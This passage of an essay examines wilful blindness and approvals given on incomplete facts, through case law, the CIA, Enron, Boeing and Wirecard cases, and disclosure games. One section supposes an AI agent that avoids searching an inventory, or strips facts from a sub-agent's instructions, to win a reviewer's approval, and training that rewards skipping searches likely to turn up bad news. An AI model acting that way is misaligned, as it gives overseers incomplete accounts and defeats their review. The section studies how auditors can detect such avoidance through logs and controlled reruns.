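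A jury convicted Rodriguez of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and he argued on appeal that the evidence had not justified an instruction on conscious avoidance. The Second Circuit said there were enough red flags, including his own remarks. It repeated an earlier ruling that, in sufficiently suspicious circumstances, "a mere failure to ask questions" can show conscious avoidance. That seems looser than the "deliberate actions" required in *Global-Tech*, unless not asking an obvious question counts as an action. The decision is fairly weak authority because it sets no precedent and the judges thought the evidence that Rodriguez actually knew was very strong.

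Other recent decisions show that a general suspicion of wrongdoing may not be enough to prove knowledge or willful blindness. In January 2026 the Second Circuit ordered the acquittal of an aircraft mechanic who had entered a plane's avionics compartment to fetch something he probably knew was illegal. Prosecutors hadn't proved that he knew it was narcotics, according to *Second Circuit Orders Acquittal in Drug Case Because Proof Isn’t Assumption* (2026). In May the court ruled that a fur company had failed to show that Amazon willfully ignored foreign sellers' 15-year scheme to avoid import charges (McLoone, *2nd Circ. Agrees Amazon Not Liable In Fur Import Evasion*, 2026). Similarly, a vague sense that the paint shop breaks rules would not make the factory manager willfully blind to 300 litres of thinner.

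### Whether avoidance is a kind of knowledge

The *Jewell* majority treated deliberate ignorance both as knowledge and as equally bad. Critics have attacked both claims. Kennedy, by then a Supreme Court justice, wrote in his lone dissent in *Global-Tech* that "willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not widen a law by analogy. He thought a jury could often infer actual knowledge from the same evidence, which would make the doctrine unnecessary. Robbins (1990), in *The Ostrich Instruction*, had already argued that judges who accept a lesser mental state than the one in the statute encroach on the legislature's power to define crimes.

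The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch accepts that it is a pretence to treat willfully ignorant defendants as if they knew the facts. His book *Criminally Ignorant* (2019) defends the pretence where the ignorant defendant is as culpable as one who knew. He measures culpability by how little regard a person's conduct shows for the interests that the law protects. According to Alexander Greenberg's *Review of Criminally Ignorant*, Sarch thinks willful ignorance is not always as culpable as knowledge, but it is when someone who suspects a fact culpably breaches a "duty to reasonably inform oneself". Ferzan (2020), also reviewing the book, describes the argument as adding the recklessness of the act to the culpable failure to inquire, which together are as culpable as acting with knowledge.

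Child (2021), in *Knowledge by any other name*, agrees that such people deserve blame but objects to calling them knowing. He thinks equal culpability should never be grounds for turning "an 'x' into a 'y'". He also worries about how far the duty reaches. An arsonist who realises that people may be inside a building could nearly always check before burning it down. Child asks whether the law would then treat him as knowing that people were inside unless he had meticulously checked every room. If so, much reckless crime would count as knowing crime.

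Hellman's *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009) argues that some lawyers and doctors are justified in cultivating ignorance about whether their clients or patients are telling the truth, and that blindness is culpable only when the decision to remain blind is unjustified. Luban's *Contrived Ignorance* (1999) describes how defense lawyers preserve deniability. They rarely ask "Did you do it?" and instead ask what evidence the client thinks the police have, frame their questions narrowly, and cut off a client who seems too eager to confess. A lawyer with those habits could approve a future plan for a client who prefers not to know the facts, without either of them lying.

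Avoiding the facts does not reliably protect lawyers either, whether or not they have a duty to inquire. Bloomberg Law's *Second Circuit Affirms Immigration Lawyer’s Fraud Conviction* (2025) describes the failed appeal of a New York lawyer who had objected to a conscious-avoidance instruction.

Greenberg offers what may be the simplest explanation, that ignorance excuses people only when it explains what they did. If a shopkeeper buys suspiciously cheap trainers for the profit, and avoids asking where they came from for the same reason, his ignorance doesn't explain the purchase. The same is true of the manager, who wants the storeroom open by April and would probably fill it whatever the inventory showed.

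The choice between these theories matters less when judging a consultation than in a criminal trial, because the lawyer lacked the same number whether the manager "knew" it or deserves to be treated as if he did. Sarch's duty to inform oneself is the most useful part of the debate because it specifies what an agent should do before consulting an advisor. An agent is excused from this duty when inquiring would be unduly harmful or burdensome, so the excuse is weakest when the agent could learn the fact with one phone call.

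### When nobody holds the whole

In a large organisation, people may not need to avoid learning the facts, because each of them knows only some of them. The storeroom manager knows about 900 litres, the paint shop foreman knows about another 300, and a safety officer at head office knows that the limit is 1,000. None of them knows that the site needs a permit. Companies sometimes divide their work this way in order to keep people ignorant, though the ignorance can also be accidental. In *Wrongs of Ignorance and Ambiguity*, Simon identifies deliberate ignorance and calculated ambiguity as recurring themes in scandals from Watergate to Enron, and argues that lawyers are especially prone to both.

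Courts sometimes respond by adding together what the employees know. In the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), a customer, James McDonough, repeatedly visited the same branch, handed a teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received a single bundle of more than $10,000 in cash. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, but the bank reported none of the 31 withdrawals in the case until it received a grand jury subpoena.

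The trial judge told jurors that if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it for poor internal communications. The First Circuit upheld the instruction and the convictions. It said that corporations divide knowledge among their staff and can't plead innocence by arguing that no single employee had combined the information.

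The doctrine is narrower than that passage suggests. The crime required willfulness as well as knowledge, and the judge did not let jurors find willfulness simply by adding up facts. They had to find that an employee had acted willfully or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. In judging indifference, they could consider whether the bank had trained its staff and checked that they complied. There was also evidence that particular people knew, including a former teller's testimony that one head teller had knowingly failed to report a McDonough withdrawal because McDonough was "a good customer". So the case doesn't show that a court would convict a company whose employees were all innocently ignorant.

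Other courts have refused to pool employees' knowledge when the law requires a guilty state of mind. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the D.C. Circuit threw out a verdict that a contractor had knowingly made false claims for government money, because the jury instruction allowed jurors to rely on its employees' collective knowledge. In a securities fraud case, *Southland Securities v. INSpire* (2004), the Fifth Circuit looked to the state of mind of the officials responsible for a statement rather than to everything the company's employees collectively knew. Savage and McCrary (2012), in *The New Willful Blindness Doctrine After Global Tech*, suggested that the Supreme Court's decision might call broad uses of collective knowledge into question. *Global-Tech* requires a belief, and pooling the numbers that three employees each know doesn't show that any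 of them believes the site is over the limit.

These objections are about punishment, and they are weaker when the question is whether an approval covers a plan. If the factory as a whole had both figures, the lawyer should have had them too, even if nobody deserves blame for the omission.

### AI agents that don't look

Suppose the factory gives the job to an AI agent that can search the site's chemical inventory in about a second. While ordering shelves for the storeroom, the agent reads a delivery note for drums of solvent addressed to the paint shop. It then asks a reviewer to approve 900 litres in the storeroom without searching the inventory. If the agent skipped the search because it took the note as a sign that the site was probably over the limit, its conduct fits the *Global-Tech* test. If it never connected the note with the permit, the failure to search was an oversight.

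The company might also split the task between agents. A lead agent reads the inventory and then instructs a sub-agent to "get approval for 900 litres in the storeroom". The sub-agent tells the reviewer everything it was given. Applying the test to the sub-agent alone would clear the whole system, just as questioning only the storeroom manager would clear the factory. An auditor has to compare the reviewer's record with everything any part of the system had, and then find out who wrote the sub-agent's instructions and what the writer had read by then. The writer could be the lead agent, or a person who designed the workflow to keep the inventory from the sub-agent.

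The auditor will need more than the final request. A log that distinguishes avoidance from oversight should contain these entries, with times:

| Log entry | Suggests avoidance | Suggests oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Text the agent had read before asking | The solvent delivery note, opened shortly before the request | Nothing about solvents outside the storeroom |
| Written reasoning | A remark that checking the site total could delay approval | No mention of a site total |
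| Searches run, cancelled or skipped | The agent searches the inventory for routine jobs but not for this permit | The agent seldom uses the inventory for any job |
| Drafts of instructions to sub-agents | An early draft includes the paint shop and the final one drops it | No draft mentions the paint shop |
| Response to warnings | The agent dismisses a prompt to check the whole site | No such prompt appeared |

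No single row is conclusive. An agent may shorten a draft to save space, and its written reasoning may omit the real reason for the choice. A missing search is especially ambiguous because most agents skip most of the searches they could run.

Rerunning the task can help the auditor distinguish avoidance from carelessness. The auditor changes only the delivery note, which mentions thinner in half the runs and dust masks in the other half. A diligent agent should search the inventory more often after reading about thinner, while a merely careless one would search about equally often in both cases. If an agent searched in 80 of 100 runs with the masks but only 20 of 100 with the thinner, it would seem to be avoiding bad news. This shows a tendency but can't prove why the agent skipped the search on the day in question.

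The legal test is hard to apply to AI systems for several reasons. It requires a belief that a fact is highly probable, but a model's estimate may change with the wording of the question, and perhaps nobody asked it for an estimate at the time. In a system of several agents, it is unclear whose belief should count. The delivery note may also no longer have been in the model's context when it wrote the request.

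It is even harder to show that an agent avoided facts deliberately. If training rewarded an agent for quick approvals, it may have learned to skip searches that tend to cause trouble, without deciding to avoid any particular fact. Its log would look like carelessness, even though the pattern keeps it from finding unfavorable facts. The "flagrant organizational indifference" in *Bank of New England* seems a better guide here than *Jewell*. An investigator can ask whether the developer tested for the habit and what it did when reviewers complained about missing facts.

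### What the agent ought to know

A standard of what the agent "ought to know" avoids most of these difficulties. The tax regulation on reliance already uses such a standard, covering facts that a taxpayer "reasonably should know" to be relevant, and insurance law has a version for applicants. The auditor then only has to establish whether a reasonable agent with the same tools and delivery note would have searched the inventory, without having to prove a belief or motive. A reasonable agent clearly would have, since the search takes a second and bears directly on the permit.

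This standard has the weakness that Child saw in Sarch's duty. An AI agent with access to every file in the company could look up almost any one of them with little effort, so a careless reading of the standard would require it to know everything. The agent would then either search without end or bury the reviewer in irrelevant documents. The standard needs a limit, which the company can set in advance by listing the searches that each kind of request requires. For a fire permit, the agent would have to check the inventory of the whole site and anything else that its own reading gives it reason to check.

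Holding an AI agent to this standard does little harm, because an agent that fails it loses only the approval and can run the search and ask again. Evidence that the agent deliberately avoided learning the facts still matters when deciding whether to let it prepare the next request.

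## Four approvals obtained on incomplete facts

The email about lacquer thinner is invented, but investigators have reconstructed several real consultations in similar detail. In the four cases below, they had the advisor's answer, the facts it was based on, and much of what the agent knew at the time.

### The CIA and the Office of Legal Counsel

In March 2002 the CIA took custody of Abu Zubaydah, whom it believed to be a senior al-Qaeda leader. It wanted to use ten coercive interrogation techniques on him, including the waterboard, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning. Torture is a federal crime, so the agency consulted the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the part of the Justice Department that tells the rest of the government what the law allows. According to *OLC Opinions on the CIA Detention and Interrogation Program* (Rockefeller, 2009), CIA lawyers first approached the office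 in April 2002.

The OLC replied on 1 August in a memo to the CIA's acting general counsel, John Rizzo, confirming oral advice from the week before. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002) concluded that the techniques would not violate the torture statute. This was a conditional approval, which holds only if the facts written into it are true and complete. The advice was "limited to these facts", all supplied by the CIA, and would not necessarily apply if they changed. The OLC also wrote that it understood the CIA to have no facts that contradicted them.

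The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) compared those facts with the agency's own files. Committee staff spent more than three years going through over six million pages.

| Fact in the memo | What the committee found |
|---|---|
| Abu Zubaydah was the third or fourth man in al-Qaeda | The claim came from a single source and had been retracted. An email on 10 July told several senior CIA officers so |
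| The interrogators were "certain" he was withholding information about planned attacks | They had written that they wanted to become highly confident he was not holding anything back |
| The CIA believed he had written al-Qaeda's manual on resisting interrogation | No CIA record supported this |
| The interrogation would not aggravate the wound he received during his capture | CIA headquarters had already agreed that interrogation would take precedence over keeping the wound free of infection |
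| Interrogators would not repeat the techniques substantially | They repeated them heavily, for days or weeks at a time |

The last row is a prediction that no file could have disproved in July 2002. The other four could have been checked before the memo was issued, but the OLC verified nothing independently.

The memo also contained an irrelevant statistic. The military used most of these techniques to train its own personnel to withstand capture, and the CIA reported that only 0.14 percent of 26,829 Air Force trainees had left the course for psychological reasons. Trainees, however, know that the people holding them are on their side. The official who supplied the figure had no experience of the waterboard, and in 2004 the CIA's inspector general reported that its use in training was "so different from subsequent Agency usage as to make it almost irrelevant".

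The CIA later used the techniques on other prisoners without asking for new formal advice. One of its lawyers told the inspector general in August 2003 that all of these prisoners were "outside the opinion", because the OLC had written the memo for Abu Zubaydah. The attorney general had by then said that the memo's principles could cover others, but not until about a year after the memo. The agency also used nudity, water dousing and other methods that it did not describe to the OLC until July 2004.

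The Justice Department learned much of this from the inspector general's review. In May 2004 Jack Goldsmith, then head of the OLC, warned the CIA that its practice might not have matched the memo's assumptions. CIA director George Tenet suspended the techniques in June.

In its reply to a draft of the Senate study, the CIA (2013) accepted that some of its statements had been wrong but denied intentionally misleading anyone. It objected that the committee had relied on documents and interviewed none of the participants. It also said it had sought the opinion because both CIA and FBI interrogators judged that Abu Zubaydah was withholding important information. That is a fair answer to the charge of invention, though such a judgment is weaker than certainty. When the study came out, the agency still said it had accurately portrayed the program's "overall nature and value" to the Justice Department.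 The committee's Republicans agreed and called the study biased, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Senate report says CIA repeatedly misled policymakers about interrogation program* (2014).

It is hard to say whether accurate facts would have changed the OLC's answer. In July 2003, Attorney General John Ashcroft received a briefing that understated how often interrogators had used the waterboard. He said the repetitions were consistent with the memo. A year later, with the inspector general's findings available, he approved nine of the ten techniques for another prisoner. He withheld approval of the waterboard, mainly because the CIA had used it differently from the way his department had approved. So the missing facts were clearly material to the waterboard but perhaps not to the other techniques, at least for lawyers this willing to approve them.

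President Obama's executive order of January 2009 barred officials from relying on the Justice Department's interrogation opinions from the previous seven years, and the department listed the August 2002 memo among them. The CIA recommended a formal process for returning OLC opinions for review when material facts change. That process would have helped with the later prisoners, but the claim about the third or fourth man was already wrong when the OLC received it.

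### Enron and Vinson & Elkins

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an accountant at the Houston energy company Enron, sent an anonymous letter to its chairman, Kenneth Lay. She wrote that she was "incredibly nervous that we will implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Her main worry was the Raptors, entities Enron had set up with LJM2, a partnership managed by its finance chief, Andrew Fastow. Enron's accounts treated the Raptors as outsiders that had promised to cover the losses on some of its investments. But the Raptors relied on Enron's own shares to pay, so Enron was in effect insuring itself.

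Lay passed the letter to the general counsel, James Derrick, and they chose Enron's regular law firm, Vinson & Elkins, to look into it. Both men knew the firm had worked on the transactions in question, but they expected it to be faster than a new firm. The U.S. House of Representatives later heard that Watkins had urged Lay to keep Vinson & Elkins and Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, out of the review because of their conflicts of interest.

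Derrick and the firm then agreed on the scope of the review, which Hendricks (2001) set out in the firm's report to Derrick, *Preliminary Investigation of Allegations of an Anonymous Employee*. The lawyers would decide only whether Watkins had raised new facts that called for a wider investigation. They would not engage in "second guessing" Andersen's accounting advice, analyse every transaction in detail or conduct a full-scale inquiry. Because her complaint was about the accounting, these terms excluded most of what she had complained about.

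Within those limits, the lawyers read board minutes and approval forms, and interviewed Watkins, eight other people at Enron and two Andersen partners. They spoke to nobody who had left the company. In their letter of 15 October, they concluded that the facts did not warrant "a further widespread investigation by independent counsel and auditors", though they warned of "bad cosmetics" and a serious risk of litigation.

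Hendricks relied on Andersen for the accounting, and Andersen was comfortable with it. But Andersen had told him that it depended on Enron for the business purpose of some transactions and the value of the assets involved. The reassurance Enron received from its lawyers therefore rested partly on information that Enron had given its auditor.

One fact in the letter might have led an independent accountant to object. Fastow and Enron's chief accounting officer volunteered that LJM2 had recovered at least its whole initial investment in each Raptor after the first transaction. Under the accounting rules, Enron could treat such an entity as separate only if an outside owner kept money worth at least 3 percent of the entity's assets at risk throughout. Andersen said the payments didn't break the rules. It may have been right about the rules, but the lawyers had agreed not to ask anyone else.

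The day after the letter was dated, Enron announced a $544 million charge connected with LJM2 and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. On 28 October, its board set up a special committee to investigate the deals with the partnerships. Enron restated nearly five years of accounts in November and went bankrupt less than a month later. In the committee's *Report of Investigation*, Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) judged that the scope and process of the law firm's review had "largely predetermined" its result. They had found the worst problems in the Raptors only by examining the transactions in detail and consulting their own accountants, the two steps that Enron and its lawyers had ruled out.

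The two inquiries also disagreed about Enron's internal safeguards. Hendricks reported that the approval procedures were "generally adhered to", and that Enron's negotiators in deals with the partnerships apparently reported to someone other than Fastow. Powers and colleagues found at least 13 transactions in which the negotiators reported to Fastow, directly or through others. Some approval forms were missing or unsigned, and the compliance boxes were already ticked on the blank form, so the forms were poor evidence of whether Enron had followed its procedures.

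Powers and his colleagues were not neutral either, since they were directors of Enron. They had no power to compel witnesses, and Fastow and Watkins both declined to talk to them. An Andersen executive dismissed the directors' report as "nothing more than a self-review", according to CNNMoney's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). The partner who had run the Vinson & Elkins review defended it at the 2006 trial of Lay and the former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling. According to the Associated Press's *Outside law firm probed complaints*, he testified that office gossip and the footnotes in financial reports had fuelled many of Watkins's concerns. But footnotes seem a sensible place to look for an accounting problem. The partner's better defence is that his letter stated its limits on the first page, so Lay and Derrick could not have mistaken it for an audit.

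Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It gave the audit committees of listed companies the authority and money to hire their own advisers, and made them responsible for handling complaints about accounting. A committee that uses this power can set the scope of a review without negotiating it with the executives whose deals are being examined.

### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

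Boeing designed the 737 Max as a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling airliner. Before American airlines could fly it, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide whether the plane was airworthy and how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need. Separate groups made the two decisions. The Aircraft Evaluation Group decided on training, and Boeing wanted it to require no more than "Level B", which a pilot could finish on a tablet in a few hours. "Level D" would have meant sessions in a full flight simulator, which cost millions of dollars, and would have made the plane harder to sell.

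The Max's larger engines tended to push its nose up during one extreme manoeuvre, a tight high-speed turn that airline passengers would never normally experience. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down. In June 2015 Boeing told the training group that MCAS could operate only in that turn, which matched the original design.

Boeing later extended MCAS to nearly the whole speed range, including the low speeds around take-off and landing. The Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, which Boeing accepted in a 2021 settlement, records that the company told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the change but not the training group. On 16 August 2016 the training group provisionally chose Level B. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the Max, who led the team responsible for informing the group, noted in an email that the approval assumed "no significant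 systems changes to the airplane", which was already false because of the change to MCAS.

According to the Justice Department, the pilot learned this on 15 November, when he encountered MCAS at low speed in a simulator. He messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague answered that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told the two of them. That seems right about what he had told the regulators up to that day. But the two men did not correct the record afterwards, and Boeing twice asked the training group to leave MCAS out of its report, saying that it operated far outside normal flight. The final report of July 2017 required Level B. Neither the report nor the manuals that American airlines gave their pilots mentioned MCAS.

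On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 Max crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The training group learned only after the crash that Boeing had expanded MCAS. An Ethiopian Airlines Max crashed the following March, and regulators around the world grounded the plane.

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA's training group, but agreed to defer the case if the company met certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, of which about $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, $500 million was for the families of the dead and only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty (AIN, *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds*, 2021).

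Prosecutors also charged the former chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, with fraud. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat. A federal jury in Texas acquitted him in March 2022 after less than two hours of deliberation. The acquittal leaves Boeing's admission in place, since the statement of facts was an agreement between Boeing and the government to which Forkner was not a party. The training group had the wrong facts either way, but the acquittal is a good reason to be cautious about the claim that Forkner deceived the FAA on purpose.

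The corporate case lasted five more years. The Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company* gives the sequence:

- **May 2024.** Prosecutors found that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate program for preventing and detecting fraud.
- **July 2024.** Boeing agreed to plead guilty to the original charge. The judge rejected the deal in December.
- **May 2025.** The two sides signed an agreement not to prosecute, and the judge dismissed the charge in November over the objections of some victims' families.
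- **March 2026.** The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, turned down the families' challenges. It refused to rehear them in May.

Boeing was therefore never convicted, though it had admitted the facts.

The FAA let the Max return to service in November 2020 with redesigned software and a requirement for simulator training, which Boeing had tried to avoid. The next month, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The law makes it harder to leave out such a system, but in 2016 Boeing had told the FAA about its system without telling the group that was deciding on training.

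*Bank of New England* pooled what a bank's employees knew, and by the same reasoning the FAA as a whole knew about MCAS. But that would be little help to the training group. An approval depends on the information the people who gave it had, and Boeing could not assume that one part of the agency would brief another.

### Wirecard and its auditors

Wirecard, a payments company based near Munich, reported large profits from business that partner firms supposedly handled for it in Asia and the Middle East. According to its books, the proceeds were in bank accounts managed by a trustee and totalled €1.9 billion by the end of 2019. The German arm of EY, one of the four biggest accounting firms, had approved Wirecard's accounts every year up to 2018.

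Auditors normally check a cash balance by asking the bank, so that the evidence doesn't come from the client. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that EY had failed for three years to get confirmation directly from OCBC, the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money. EY had instead relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard. Wirecard had chosen the trustee and could influence what reached the auditors, even though the material looked like outside evidence.

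The *Financial Times* had been questioning Wirecard's Asian business for years, and in October 2019 the company's supervisory board hired another big accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether the partner business was real. By then Wirecard was saying the money had moved to two banks in the Philippines under a new trustee. In June both banks told EY that the documents showing the balances were false and that Wirecard was not their customer. They also said some of their junior employees seemed to have helped produce the documents, so even a letter from a real branch with a real signature might have been worthless. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard filed for insolvency on 25 June.

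Jan Marsalek, the executive who had overseen Wirecard's Asian business, fled in June 2020. In May 2022 a Munich court declared the company's accounts for 2017 and 2018 void after the insolvency administrator sued. The criminal trial of the former chief executive, Markus Braun, opened in Munich that December. A former manager of the Dubai subsidiary testified that the partner business was a sham. Braun denied the charges, and his lawyers argued that the business existed but that others had stolen the proceeds. In both versions, the money was not where the trustee had said it was.

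In 2021 Germany gave its financial regulator stronger powers, raised auditors' liability for mistakes and required listed companies to change audit firms after ten years. In 2023 Germany's audit oversight body fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies for two years. Changing firms may help because a new auditor has no old habits to defend, but a new auditor who wrote to the same trustee would have received the same letter.

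### Which safeguards would have worked

Each record failed mainly in one way, and a safeguard that suits one case can be useless in another.

| Case | Main mechanism | Would probably have caught it | Would not have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | Inaccurate facts | The OLC reads the cables and emails behind each important claim | A clause limiting the advice to the stated facts |
| Enron | Narrow scope | The audit committee sets the scope and hires its own accountants | A signed promise that every answer to the lawyers was true |
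| Boeing | Facts that changed | Any change to the flight controls reopens every approval that relied on the old design | A thorough check of the June 2015 briefing |
| Wirecard | Compromised source of verification | The auditor contacts the bank's head office through details it finds for itself | More documents from the trustee |

Nobody had the job of checking whether the condition in the OLC's memo held, although the clause looks like a safeguard. It let the OLC say later that it had approved something else, and it gave the CIA notice that wrong facts could undo the approval. Boeing's approval had a similar condition, which did not hold on the day the FAA gave the approval. Someone needs to test conditions like these at the start and again whenever the plan changes.

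In the CIA case, too, access to the files may not have been enough. A lawyer who read the cables would have found the retraction and the decision about the wound, but only reports from the interrogations could have shown how often interrogators went on to use the waterboard. The FBI's surveillance applications to a secret court, where agents have a duty of candour, suggest that even under a strict rule about accuracy, someone still needs to read the underlying documents.

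Enron is the case where truthful answers would have made the least difference, because the lawyers had agreed not to judge the accounting and already had in their notes a fact that an independent accountant might have pursued. FTX's lawyers likewise worked on documents related to the central problem without addressing the problem itself. A more independent law firm would have helped only if it had insisted on different terms.

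In the Boeing case, the useful safeguard would have been an administrative one, a list of who had relied on the old description of MCAS. With that list, the training group would have learned of the expansion when the engineers made it, before anyone had a motive to hide it. By November 2016 the pilots had celebrated the approval, and correcting the record would have put it at risk. A few days before the simulator session, the chief technical pilot had written that telling the regulators about a different change would be "a huge threat" to the training decision. The threat of punishment would not have helped at the first stage, when the engineers knew about the change and the pilots didn't.

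Auditors have legal powers to demand information from a company, but those powers are little help when a forger answers for the bank. An auditor in EY's position could have asked for something harder to forge than a letter, such as a transfer of a large part of the balance to an account the auditor could see. This test would not have helped the OLC or Vinson & Elkins, because they had no single number to check.

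All four cases are known because planes crashed, two companies went bankrupt, and the CIA's inspector general and a Senate committee obtained internal files that outsiders almost never see. Most advisors' records, like the factory lawyer's email, never get that kind of scrutiny.

These cases therefore can't show how often agents obtain approvals on incomplete facts, or which mechanism is the most common. Narrow scope may well be underrepresented, because it leaves no false statement for an investigator to find. The cases also provide little evidence of how often safeguards succeed. If an engineer had told the training group about MCAS in 2016, each pilot would have had a few more hours of training, and probably nobody would have written a report about it.

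## What an approval is worth when the agent chooses the evidence

Someone who has to decide today whether to trust an approval can't wait for an inspector general or a bankruptcy. They have only the evidence the agent showed and some idea of the agent's motives. Economists study this problem with disclosure games, in which a sender decides how much of their evidence to show, and a receiver sees that part and makes a decision that affects both. In a consultation, the agent is the sender and the advisor is the receiver. Each understands the other's motives, so the advisor can also draw conclusions from what the agent doesn't show.

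### Why silence can give the agent away

The classic result is that an agent who can't lie may also be unable to hide anything. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a monopolist who sells closed boxes, each holding from 0 to 100 apples. The seller can label a box with the exact number, make a vaguer true statement such as "at least three", or say nothing.

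Suppose that every number is equally likely and that buyers treat an unlabelled box as average, so they pay for 50 apples.

1. A seller with more than 50 apples loses money by saying nothing, so he labels his box.
2. Buyers realise that unlabelled boxes now hold 50 apples at most, or 25 on average, and pay for 25.
3. A seller with 26 to 50 apples now does better by labelling his box too.
4. The average falls again, and so on until only the empty boxes have no label.

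Economists call this unravelling. Vague labels don't help the seller, because buyers always assume the worst that his statement allows. If he writes "at least six", they conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Grossman assumed that the seller would never deal with these buyers again, so the result doesn't depend on the seller caring about his reputation.

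Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. Let e be the buyer's estimate of the product's quality if he saw all the data, and m his estimate after the salesman's actual report. The salesman could always reveal everything, so he never makes a report that leaves m below e. A rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so m and e must have the same average over all the products the salesman might have. Since m is never below e, the two must always be equal, and the salesman's report gives the buyer the same estimate as full disclosure would.

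Both arguments need three assumptions:

- **The receiver can verify the evidence.** Buyers can count the apples afterwards and demand their money back. "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", one of Grossman's examples, is too vague for anyone to check.
- **Disclosure is free.** That doctor might have to teach a patient four years of medicine to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers.
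- **The receiver knows what the sender holds.** Buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom pointed out that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

The third assumption fails in the factory. If the lawyer knew that the manager had the inventory for the whole site, an email that mentioned only the storeroom would suggest that the total was over the limit. But a manager who had never looked at the inventory could have sent the same email.

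The value of an approval also depends on how much evidence the advisor has time to review. In another version of Milgrom's game, the buyer can take in only k pieces of data, and the salesman shows him the k most favourable. The buyer then assumes that none of the rest is better than the worst one he has seen. If the manager has 20 inspection reports and the lawyer has time for three, the lawyer should expect to see the best three and assume that the other 17 are no better than the worst of those.

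### When the agent may have nothing to show

Dye (1985) asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. In one scenario, which *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises, a manager may have no evidence, and a manager who has some can pretend to have none. A manager who knows nothing can't prove it, as *With a Grain of Salt* (2023) explains in its own version of the model, so he has to stay silent. Managers with bad news can therefore hide among those with no news, and the unravelling stops.

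Suppose 20% of plans are unlawful and, whether or not a plan is lawful, the agent has proof of its status with probability q. The agent shows proof that its plan is lawful but withholds proof that it is unlawful, because showing that would guarantee a refusal. An agent with no proof has nothing to show.

All the unlawful plans therefore arrive without proof, whether or not the agent knows about the problem. Lawful plans arrive without proof only when the agent doesn't have any, which happens with probability 1 − q. The chance that a silent agent's plan is unlawful is

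0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8(1 − q)).

For 1,000 plans, this gives:

| q | Lawful plans with proof | Plans without proof | Share of those that are unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 400 | 600 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 720 | 280 | 71% |
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 100% |

How strongly silence suggests that a plan is unlawful thus depends on how likely the agent was to have the evidence. An advisor who refuses any plan that is more likely than not to be unlawful should approve silent agents' plans when q is below 0.75 and refuse them when it is higher. At q = 0.9, refusing them blocks the 200 unlawful plans but also 80 lawful ones.

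A reliable log of what the agent has seen makes its silence informative. If the log shows that a silent agent held proof, the plan is certainly unlawful in this example, because the agent would have shown proof that the plan was lawful. If the log shows that it held none, the risk that the plan is unlawful is the original 20%. The agent can therefore no longer hide unfavorable proof by pretending to have none, and honest agents with nothing to show are no longer suspected of hiding something.

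An imperfect log still helps. At q = 0.5, 100 of the 600 silent agents are hiding bad proof. A log that exposes 80 of them leaves 520 silent plans, of which 120 are unlawful, so the risk that a silent plan is unlawful falls from 33% to 23%. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found that managers also lower the threshold above which they disclose information when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has received any.

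The Office of Legal Counsel could have reasoned this way in 2002. It knew that the CIA was holding Abu Zubaydah and had its own reports on him, so q was close to 1 for most of the facts in the memo. A claim about his rank without a supporting cable should have made the lawyers suspicious.

### Whether people are sceptical enough

These calculations assume that the advisor notices what is missing and draws the right conclusion. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do so in a simple game. A sender chose whether to disclose private information, and a receiver then acted on the disclosure or on the sender's silence. The researchers also recorded the players' beliefs so they could distinguish mistaken beliefs from careless moves.

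Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers' actions and stated beliefs suggested that many weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. So unravelling failed even without Dye's complication, and the senders seem to have expected it to fail.

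The table shows how many unlawful plans this mistake can let through. Suppose q is 0.9 and an advisor accepts a risk of up to 25%. If he ignores the silence and still puts the risk at 20%, he approves all 280 silent plans, 200 of which are unlawful. He would approve none of them if he knew the true risk was 71%.

Unlike players in a laboratory game, a lawyer has professional reasons to ask what a client has left out. But the condition about feedback may be harder to meet outside the laboratory. Players can learn the answer after every round, whereas the factory's lawyer may never hear about the paint shop. An organisation could provide some feedback by checking a few approved plans each year and telling the advisor which facts were missing.

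### When the agent decides what to find out

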